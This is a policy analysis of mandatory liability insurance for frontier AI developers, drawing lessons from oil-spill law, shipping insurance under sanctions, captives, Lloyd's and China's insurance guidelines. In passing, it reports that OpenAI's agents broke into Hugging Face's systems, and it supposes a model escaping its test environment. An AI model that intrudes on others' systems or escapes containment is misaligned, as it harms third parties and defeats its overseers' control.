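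Trout's 2025 proposal leaves more of the existing law in place and concentrates on the insurance. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, or the wider effects of large numbers of AI agents. They would also need a strong credit rating, such as an A from AM Best, so that developers could not choose a cheap insurer that would be unable to pay. The proposal would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they would share the developer's overconfidence and its hurry to beat rivals.

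Weil's approach differs mainly in requiring insurance that begins where the developer's own assets run out. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and the law requires $10 billion of cover. If the developer's own money counts, it can meet the requirement without buying insurance, and a $30 billion judgment leaves victims $10 billion short. If the cover must come on top of its assets, victims can receive the full $30 billion. The premium would be lower than for insurance that pays from the first dollar, because the insurer pays only for losses above $20 billion.

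A developer's assets can shrink quickly after an accident. If the insurance covers only losses above $20 billion and the developer can by then raise only $5 billion, up to $15 billion of losses would go unpaid. To prevent this, the law would have to make the insurer pay as soon as the developer's money ran out, and the insurer would charge more for that.

### How oil companies prove that they can pay

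The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 shows how proof of funds works. Congress passed it after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The act makes a ship's owner or operator strictly liable for a spill, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. It also lets people recover lost profits even if their own property was not damaged, which ordinary negligence law usually does not allow.

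Most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American ports:

1. The operator calculates the most it could owe under the act, based mainly on the ship's size and type. At about $2,500 per gross ton, a modern tanker of 60,000 gross tons needs about $150 million.
2. It shows that it can pay through insurance, a guarantee, a bond or its own accounts. An operator that relies on its own accounts must have enough working capital and net worth in the United States.
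3. The Coast Guard issues the certificate, and can turn away or detain a ship that lacks one.
4. After a spill, victims can claim directly from the insurer or guarantor, which has few defences. It can't refuse to pay them because the shipowner broke an ordinary term of the policy.

A similar right to claim directly from the insurer would help victims of an AI accident if the developer went bankrupt, because they would not have to share the insurance money with its other creditors, such as chip suppliers. An AI certificate could not be enforced at ports, but lawmakers could instead forbid a developer to release a model, or sell access to it, without valid cover.

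The required amounts have proved much too low for the worst spills. In 1990 Congress required companies with offshore oil facilities to prove they could pay $150 million. In 1996 it cut this to $35 million for most facilities in federal waters, but kept $150 million as the maximum for the riskiest. Even the maximum is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of what Deepwater Horizon cost BP. The 1990 act also capped BP's liability for damages, excluding clean-up costs, at $75 million, but BP agreed not to rely on the cap. By 2023 the government had raised the cap to about $168 million, mainly to reflect inflation.

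Smaller accidents can exceed the limits too. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled oil. The law limited the tanker owner's liability to about $45 million, and a federal fund reimbursed another $88 million of clean-up costs. The fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout considers such funds the form of insurance with the worst moral hazard, because a careful company pays as much per barrel as a reckless one.

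### A limit that is too low

An AI mandate could repeat this mistake by letting developers comply with cover that gives victims little protection. Trout describes a bad mandate that would require many developers and deployers to buy about $100 million of cover each. In the $30 billion example, that cover would pay a third of 1 per cent of the judgment. He expects insurers to exclude catastrophic risks if the law lets them, wait for claims before studying the risk closely, and compete on price. The largest companies would use their captives.

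Congress or a regulator could raise the required amount of cover each year in line with inflation or developers' use of computing power. Linking it to inflation alone would probably raise it too slowly, because prices rise by a few per cent a year while the abilities of AI agents grow far faster. A law could also require officials to review the amount whenever developers' models reach a new level of ability.

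Trout's $2 billion is a much better starting point, although it would pay less than 7 per cent of a $30 billion judgment. The case for requiring it therefore depends heavily on whether the insurer would make the developer safer, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Whatever the amount, capping a rich developer's liability at the level of its insurance would leave victims worse off than no mandate at all.

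### A limit that nobody will insure

If the required limit is so high that insurers refuse to sell the cover, the mandate becomes a ban on frontier AI. Trout expects the market to fail at limits well below $2 billion, probably not far above $500 million. He does not want a ban, and calls stopping AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

He would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a more expensive alternative if they don't. Under that alternative, the government would force insurers to cover developers through a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share one kind of risk. If five developers each needed $2 billion, the association could owe $10 billion in the worst year, which is less than 1 per cent of American property and casualty insurers' surplus in 2024. The industry could survive that, but insurers would have good reason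 to object to covering a risk they can't price, and customers who buy home and car insurance might pay part of the cost.

Experience with the Oil Pollution Act gives some reason to expect that companies would sell cover to AI developers if the law required it. In 1994 the mutuals that insure most of the world's large ships refused to provide the guarantees the Act required, mainly because victims could claim from them directly. Shipowners warned that oil deliveries to the United States could stop, but specialist companies sold the guarantees instead and deliveries continued. However, the specialists took on only part of the risk because most shipowners already had pollution cover from the mutuals, and frontier AI developers have no comparable cover.

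A gradual start would be safer. The law could require $300 million of cover in the first year, which insurers can apparently supply, and raise the amount on fixed dates to give developers time to build a mutual. Developers might still delay, hoping Congress would postpone the increases. To discourage this, the law could have the joint association start automatically if the mutual was not ready.

### Small developers and open models

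Insurers suggested to Trout that annual premiums would be 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, so $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. This is roughly a day's revenue for Anthropic, but a start-up worth $1 billion could not afford it. When Texas began to require financial guarantees from drillers, those that left the market were mostly small firms with poor environmental records, but small AI developers aren't necessarily dangerous.

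Trout would avoid most of this problem by applying the requirement only to the few developers at the frontier. If the law also applied to smaller companies, he suggests that the required cover could depend on how much they do. He also argues that banning captives protects competition, because if the largest companies could insure themselves, insurers would have too few customers left to justify a market, and smaller developers would have nowhere to buy cover.

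A law requiring cover could borrow its thresholds from existing laws. Connecticut defines a large frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. It counts the revenue of companies under the same ownership, so a large company can't avoid the rules by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But a revenue threshold would exempt a poor company with a very powerful model, even though such a company would be the least able to pay its victims.

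Open-weight developers are harder to insure. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. After release, the developer can't withdraw the model or see how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. An insurer would therefore struggle to measure the risk, and claims could arrive for years after the developer stops earning money from the model. A claims-made policy would protect the developer only while it kept paying premiums.

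One solution is for developers to pay a single premium before release, covering claims over, say, the following ten years. The premium could be low for a model that tests show to be weak, and extremely high for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Exempting all open models would be easier to administer, but it would let developers avoid insurance by releasing their most dangerous models openly.

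### Lobbying and public regulation

Insurers that have to cover developers could save money by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout gives three reasons to worry less about this. Lawyers for injured people also lobby. Courts in many places tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured. And Deng and Zanjani found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence on the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

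Their study is reassuring about ordinary insurers, but less so about a mutual. Developers would own the mutual, so its lobbying would serve companies that already want to limit their liability. A legislature could reduce this risk by putting independent directors on the mutual's board and making it publish what it spends on lobbying.

A mandate might also weaken public regulation. Officials could decide that insurers were handling the problem and never hire the experts they need to check a frontier model themselves. Trout accepts this concern but argues that private and public oversight can strengthen each other. He describes how INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, once found that a power company was ignoring its warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. INPO's warnings had more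 force because a government agency could act on them.

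## How does the location of the capital decide which rules bind?

A government can influence a company indirectly, through the money the company depends on. Anyone who supplies that money can attach conditions to it, and must also obey the law where they do business. The location of capital therefore means both the type of institution that holds it, which determines who writes the conditions, and the place where that institution operates, which determines which government can change them.

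This has been very effective in shipping, at least until shipowners found other insurers. It is much weaker for frontier AI developers, because nobody demands proof of insurance before they release a model, and the richest of them could manage without any. Businesses that deploy AI are more exposed. A decision made in London could end an American business's cover for AI losses.

### Why ports demand proof of insurance

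Shipowners buy most of their liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are insurers they own jointly. The clubs pay for oil spills, collisions, injured crew and the removal of wrecks. The twelve clubs in the International Group insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, the twelve clubs share the next $90 million, and reinsurers cover most of the rest.

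Ports have good reason to ask for proof of this cover, because a ship is often its owner's only asset and may be worth nothing once it has sunk outside the harbour. Under an international convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate of insurance. The club first confirms the cover in a document called a blue card. The country where the ship is registered then issues the certificate, and port officials can turn away a tanker without one.

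### Iranian oil in 2012

To put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme, the EU, which then included Britain, agreed in January 2012 to stop its companies from importing Iranian oil or insuring ships that carried it. The ban on liability insurance took full effect on 1 July. A Japanese shipowner taking Iranian oil to Japan broke no European law but could still lose its cover, because even the Japanese shipowners' insurance club relied on European reinsurance.

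The US Energy Information Administration put Iran's oil exports at about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 and 1.5 million in 2012. The International Energy Agency first estimated that imports of Iranian crude fell from about 1.7 million barrels a day in June 2012 to 1 million in July. The insurance ban was only one cause of the fall in exports, though CSIS presents the fall as a result of the ban. European refiners had also stopped buying the oil, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled the payments.

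The importers' responses are better evidence that the insurance mattered. Japan passed a law under which its government would cover up to $7.6 billion of liability per tanker. South Korea suspended its purchases, then resumed them after Iran agreed to deliver the oil in insured Iranian tankers. Both countries wanted the oil and had to replace European cover to get it.

Insurers can also close a shipping route without a government order. According to CSIS, war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz ended on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Without it, the financial risk was too high for shipowners, even if they could find a willing crew.

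### Russian oil from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU and Britain planned a similar insurance ban on Russian oil. American officials feared that removing so much oil from the market would raise prices everywhere, so the G7 countries and their allies compromised. From 5 December 2022, their insurers could cover a cargo of Russian crude only if it had sold for $60 a barrel or less. The clubs rarely saw the sales contracts, so they relied on signed statements about the price from shipowners and traders.

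Russia kept exporting oil but earned less from it. Its finance ministry reported an average price of $49.48 a barrel for its main crude in January 2023, more than $30 below the international benchmark. The International Energy Agency estimated that in March 2023 Russia's oil exports were the highest in almost three years, while its revenue from them was 43 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Not all of this was due to the cap. Oil prices had been unusually high in March 2022, and Europe had stopped buying most Russian oil. *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap on Russian Oil Prices* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) attributes the discount mainly to longer voyages to India and the bargaining power of Indian buyers.

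### Ships with cover that nobody can check

The cap gave Russia a strong reason to find ships that did not need Western insurance. Traders bought old tankers, often through companies whose real owners are hard to identify. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that this "shadow fleet" carried 2.4 million barrels a day in June 2022 and 4.1 million in June 2024, about 70 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

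Many of these ships have Russian insurance. Russia's central bank raised the capital of the state reinsurer from 71 billion to 300 billion roubles in 2022, and India lets approved Russian insurers cover ships that enter its ports. Outsiders struggle to judge whether these insurers could or would pay for a large spill. Some certificates are false. Norwegian authorities investigated Ro Marine, an unlicensed company whose forged insurance documents turned up on tankers carrying Russian oil.

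Governments have tried to check ships' insurance at sea as well as in port. In December 2022 Turkey demanded letters from insurers confirming that they would cover each tanker passing through its straits. The clubs refused, because Turkey wanted a promise that would hold even if the ship had broken sanctions. More than 20 tankers queued for days, most of them carrying oil from Kazakhstan that the sanctions did not cover. Two years later Britain and five countries around the Baltic said they would ask suspicious ships for proof of insurance as they passed. But international law gives a passing ship much more freedom than one entering port, so a captain may decline to answer.

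The sanctions therefore left some oil tankers with worse insurance than before. If one of these tankers causes a spill, coastal residents may be unable to collect from its insurer. An AI insurance mandate could leave victims in the same position if it let developers comply by showing a certificate from an insurer that nobody had examined.

### What gives a supplier of money leverage

Three conditions made shipping insurance powerful:

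- A few clubs and their reinsurers supplied most of the capital.
- Ports checked for proof of cover.
- Shipowners had few acceptable substitutes.

Suppose a tanker owner can earn an extra $5 million from a forbidden cargo, but would lose $15 million of other business if its club withdrew cover. The owner will refuse the cargo. If the owner can instead pay $1 million for another certificate that ports accept, it will take the cargo and come out $4 million ahead.

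By the same reasoning, a frontier developer would not delay a model by a month, at a cost of $2 billion in sales, to keep a $300 million policy. Even if it were certain to have an accident that used up the whole policy, it would lose less by going without insurance.

The insurer would have much more leverage if the developer could not sell the model without a policy. No law imposes that condition today, but Amazon and Google could, since almost half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms. Business customers could too. CSIS says they routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the right insurance, which already gives insurers some influence over small companies that sell AI agents. A frontier developer has more bargaining power because its customers have few alternatives.

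An organisation that supplies nothing a developer needs can only make requests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed and that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time.

### Captives in Vermont and Bermuda

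A developer that insures itself through a captive can choose where to license it. Vermont and Bermuda are the best-known choices, each with roughly 600 captives. Vermont requires at least $250,000 of capital for a captive that insures only its owner, while Bermuda requires $120,000 for the simplest kind. Regulators in both places can demand more if the captive's risks are large.

These regulators want to know whether the captive can pay its claims. Vermont reviews the captive's business plan and accounts, and forbids it to lend money to its parent without permission. But Vermont does not inspect the parent's factories or software, and does not have to approve the policy's wording. Captives also bring fees, taxes and jobs to their domicile, so a regulator that became too demanding could lose captives to another state or island.

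A company that locates its captive in another jurisdiction is still subject to the laws of the places where it operates. BP's captive was in Guernsey, but BP still had to pay for Deepwater Horizon under American law. A company's home state may also object to a captive located elsewhere. In 2018 Washington State's insurance commissioner pursued Microsoft's captive, which was licensed in Arizona, for selling insurance to Microsoft without paying Washington's tax. The captive paid about $877,000 in tax, interest and penalties. Washington later passed a law that lets such captives operate if they register and pay the tax.

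A captive's location can change its taxes and capital requirements, but has little effect on how safely its parent must behave. If a law requires cover from a licensed insurer, the captive may have to work through one. That insurer issues the policy and passes the risk back to the captive, usually charging a fee and requiring collateral from the captive. A government would do better to impose safety conditions through that insurer than through the captive.

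### Policies that American states do not approve

State approval of AI exclusions applies only to insurers that the state licenses. A business that cannot find suitable cover from them can turn to the surplus lines market, where insurers may sell policies without state approval of the wording or prices. According to AM Best, insurers in this market collected about $130 billion in premiums in 2024.

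Lloyd's of London is the largest seller of surplus lines insurance in the United States. A broker normally has to show that licensed insurers have declined the risk, although this step isn't required for many large companies buying coverage. Only the customer's home state can tax and regulate the sale. If a surplus lines insurer fails, state guaranty associations generally do not pay its customers' claims.

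A state that refused to approve an AI exclusion would therefore protect only some businesses. Licensed insurers might stop covering the riskiest users of AI, who would then have to buy policies from surplus lines insurers, which can choose their own exclusions. But this freedom also lets specialist insurers try new AI cover without waiting for 50 regulators to approve it.

CSIS recommends that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, agree on how broad the exclusions should be. The association's existing AI guidance covers only insurers' own use of the technology. CSIS also suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less to cover AI systems that have passed an outside audit. A discount would give deployers a useful incentive but would be too small to affect a rich developer.

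### The order from London

Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, accept risks under common rules. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, told insurers to plan how they would reduce silent cyber cover. That July, Lloyd's ordered every syndicate to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses. The order applied to some property policies from January 2020 and to the remaining kinds of insurance by July 2021.

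Syndicates had little choice but to follow Lloyd's order, because Lloyd's approves their business plans and they cannot trade in the market without its permission. An American factory owner might therefore find a new cyber exclusion at renewal, although no American official took part in the decision. In 2022 Lloyd's went further and told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

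Trout and colleagues propose that the same British regulator, or the council that governs Lloyd's, encourage or direct insurers to end silent AI cover by a fixed date. CSIS wants American insurers to face a similar deadline. An order from London could reach widely because Lloyd's backs several start-ups that sell AI cover, including Armilla, Testudo and AIUC.

Regulators can order insurers to state clearly what they cover without requiring them to cover more. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond with new exclusions, as they did for cyber risk, but expects customers who can see a gap to demand a product that fills it. That may happen for ordinary losses, but for a catastrophic loss, customers would only learn sooner that nobody will sell them enough insurance.

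Insurers may also lack the information to set sensible conditions. Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. According to CSIS, the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models because developers restrict some releases and the best models now pass public tests too easily.

### Shareholders, investors and attorneys general

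A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its main risks, as Anthropic did with its doubts about insurers' capacity. This requirement depends on where a company sells its shares, so it would also apply to a foreign developer listed in New York.

Disclosure rules penalize companies for misleading investors, not for selling dangerous products. After a software fault exposed the private data of Google+ users, shareholders sued Alphabet. They alleged that it had described such problems as only a possibility when it already knew about the fault. A federal appeals court let part of the lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. A developer that knew a model had escaped its test environment could face a similar claim if it told investors only that this might happen. It could avoid the claim by disclosing the escape, even if it took no other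 action.

Private investors can make more specific demands. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the sum would be much smaller if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and investors wanted the business to have a more conventional structure.

OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters and assets. Both officials supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They allowed it in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit would keep the power to halt a model's release. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

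This is the clearest case so far of a safety rule for a frontier developer that depended on where its capital was. SoftBank supplied the money, but its known condition was about OpenAI's structure. The safety condition came from state officials, who had authority because part of OpenAI's wealth belonged to a charity under their jurisdiction. They would have much less leverage over a developer that had never been a charity.

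### Could the White House accord cost directors their insurance?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

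The accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could make the accord more effective. According to Hindustan Times' account of a Wall Street Journal article, he said an insurer could in some circumstances deny directors' and officers' (D&O) cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the accord.

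That is a narrower claim than saying that a breach of the accord would void the insurance. Breaking a voluntary promise would not normally cancel a policy that doesn't mention it. Sacks's version could work as follows:

1. The internal team tells the board committee about a serious weakness in a model.
2. The company applies for a new D&O policy and says it knows of nothing likely to lead to a claim.
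3. The weakness causes an accident, and shareholders sue the directors.
4. The insurer finds the team's report and refuses to pay because the application was false.

Even then, many policies protect directors who did not know that the application was false. Exclusions for deliberate wrongdoing usually apply only after a court has made a final finding, and most such lawsuits settle before that. Boeing's insurers paid the whole $237.5 million settlement of a lawsuit claiming that its directors had failed to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX. No insurer is known to have denied cover because of the accord.

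The place of incorporation can also affect which state's law governs an insurance policy. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), Delaware's highest court applied Delaware law to the directors' and officers' policy of Dole, a food company based in California. California bars insurance for wilful wrongdoing, but the court held that Delaware allows cover even for fraud. A developer incorporated in Delaware may therefore be able to keep cover for its directors that the state where it is based would forbid.

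Directors of a rich company may not need an insurer. When Tesla found D&O insurance too expensive in 2020, Elon Musk agreed to provide up to $100 million of cover himself for a year. Since 2022, Delaware has also let companies insure their directors through a captive, within limits. Musk signed the accord for xAI, so at least one signatory has already used an arrangement that avoids a D&O insurer's conditions.

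Sacks's idea could also discourage honest reporting. If directors might lose their cover because of a written warning, managers have a reason to give the warning orally or not look for the problem. The insurer could reduce this risk by promising to cover companies that report a weakness and fix it within a set time.

### China tells insurers to expand

China's government is trying to increase insurance cover for new technologies. On 2 March 2026 four of its agencies published guidelines with 20 measures on technology insurance, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026). The agencies called for better sharing of the risks of major technological breakthroughs and for simpler, cheaper policies for small technology companies.

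*金诚同达保险新规速递2026年第一期(中英双语)* (2026), a digest by the Beijing law firm JT&N, describes the principle as "government guidance, market-based operation". The guidelines name AI, computer chips and quantum technology as areas for new insurance products. They also direct insurers to invest more of their own funds in new technology, so the same insurer could cover an AI company and own part of it. If the company caused a disaster, the insurer could lose money on both the policy and the investment.

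Local authorities have added subsidies and targets. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports premium subsidies of 24.7 million yuan for 436 companies, an average of about 57,000 yuan ($8,200) each. The Shenzhen government's draft plan, *深圳市关于保险业助力科技创新和产业发展的行动方案（2026-2028年）*, sets targets of more than 10 per cent annual growth in technology insurance premiums and at least 30 new insurance products a year in fields such as AI and drones.

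Chinese insurers have the same worries as American ones. 薛 (2026) writes in *共保体加速落地*, a China Securities Journal report, that they are often afraid or unwilling to cover new technologies because the risks are high and past data are scarce. They have responded by forming pools. In May 2026, 13 insurers set up the country's first AI insurance pool in Shenzhen, with six sub-pools for AI models, computing power and uses such as self-driving vehicles. In Guangdong, the regional financial regulator coordinated a similar pool for commercial space companies, led by the local branch of the state-controlled insurer PICC.

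It is too early to say how much catastrophic AI cover this will produce. Xinhua reports that Chinese technology insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025 and that premiums rose by 44 per cent. The 8 trillion yuan is the sum of policy limits across many kinds of technology, so it is a poor guide to what an AI developer could collect after one accident. Shanghai's chip insurance pool, for example, provided 2.27 trillion yuan of cover to 33 companies in one year, much of it presumably for factories and equipment.

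CSIS contrasts this expansion with the retreat of American insurers and says that Chinese companies face no similar retreat. The reluctance 薛 describes suggests that this claim is too strong. State direction can also make insurers less effective at disciplining their customers. An underwriter who has to meet a growth target may find it hard to reject a dangerous customer, especially one the government considers strategically important.

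According to JT&N, China also aims to make liability insurance compulsory for drones by 2027 and to check for it as part of flight approval. An operator without insurance would then be unable to fly legally, much as a tanker without a certificate cannot enter a port. There is no equivalent insurance check for AI models.

In July 2026, China's national regulator and the Shanghai government announced measures to make the city an international reinsurance centre (Shanghai Municipal People's Government, *Several Measures for Accelerating the Development of Shanghai into an International Reinsurance*, 2026). If Chinese insurers could reinsure large risks in Shanghai instead of London, European sanctions or a Lloyd's order would affect them less.

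### Who could set conditions for an AI developer

The table applies these cases to a frontier developer. The last column separates what has happened from what is only an inference about AI.

| Source of money | Who writes the conditions | What they can inspect | Penalty for a breach | How the developer can escape | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds | The board | Everything, if managers report it honestly | Dismissal of managers | The board changes its mind | BP chose to bear its largest risks; inference for AI |
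| Captive | The parent, within the domicile's financial rules | The captive's plans and accounts | An order to add capital, or loss of its licence | Move the captive | Microsoft's dispute over tax; inference for AI safety |
| Commercial insurers | Underwriters, reinsurers and their regulators | Application forms and agreed tests | A higher price, refusal or an unpaid claim | Use another insurer or none | Lloyd's order on cyber cover; inference for training |
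| Mutual | The members, through its board | Whatever members agree to show | A higher price or expulsion | Leave and go uninsured | The nuclear mutual NEIL; inference for AI |
| Public shareholders | Securities regulators, and shareholders with enough votes | Published accounts and warnings | Lawsuits, votes and share sales | Disclose the risk, or keep control with the founders | Alphabet's settlement |
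| Lenders and private investors | The investor, by contract | Accounts, collateral and anything else agreed | Less money, or early repayment | Find another investor | SoftBank's terms for OpenAI; inference for safety |
| The state | Legislators and officials | Whatever the law allows | Fines, court orders or loss of support | Lobby, sue or move | The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI |

Institutions that can examine the developer most closely often have the weakest reason to stop it. The board can see everything but wants the company to grow, and members of a mutual may prefer lax standards for themselves. Commercial insurers would lose money in an accident, but they see much less and have little coverage to withhold. The state can impose the strongest penalties, though it may lack the expertise to know when to use them.

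### A developer that needs no insurer

The idea that the location of capital determines which rules bind applies best to companies that need outside money. If a developer is rich enough to refuse an insurer's conditions, its own board decides how much risk is acceptable.

However much cash a developer has, it still owes damages to people it wrongfully harms, and governments can restrict its products directly. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The controls did not require any insurer's cooperation, and Anthropic could not have avoided them by moving its insurance to Bermuda.

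A rich developer also depends on suppliers that it cannot quickly replace, however much it pays. Very few companies can provide enough advanced chips or data centres for a frontier model, so these suppliers meet two of the conditions that made the shipping clubs powerful. A chip supplier could in theory demand a safety audit before each delivery. But it earns money when developers train larger models, so it would probably demand one only if the law required it.

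A legislature could restore an insurer's leverage by making cover compulsory and barring self-insurance. It would also have to decide which insurers qualify. The shadow fleet can keep sailing because some checkpoints accept insurance certificates that others would reject. Similarly, if California required cover from a strong insurer and another country did not, a developer could run its models in that country and sell access to customers elsewhere. To prevent this, California would have to apply the rule to sales within the state as well as to developers based there.

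### Who holds private rule-makers to account?

Voters cannot remove an underwriter the way they can remove a legislator who passes a bad AI law. CSIS acknowledges "something uncomfortable" about letting private companies set safety standards when they need to consider only their own losses. State regulators check that insurers are solvent and treat customers fairly, but generally do not decide which risks insurers should accept.

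CSIS replies that legislation is often impossible to pass or out of date by the time it takes effect, and that insurance was the only regulator of corporate cybersecurity that kept up with the technology. But Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security, so speed is a weak argument for relying on insurers as regulators.

Governments may also use insurers for purposes unrelated to safety. The European ban targeted the insurance of tankers carrying Iranian oil because that was an effective way to hurt Iran's economy. If AI companies came to depend on a few insurers in London or New York, the British or American government could use those insurers to cut off a foreign developer, however safe its models were. Other countries would then have a reason to create their own insurers, as Russia and China are doing with reinsurance.

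Fire safety codes combine private expertise with public control. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, and elected officials can change them first. AI insurers could publish their safety requirements in the same way. Developers could then challenge rules they thought useless, and people who might be harmed could object to rules that were too weak.
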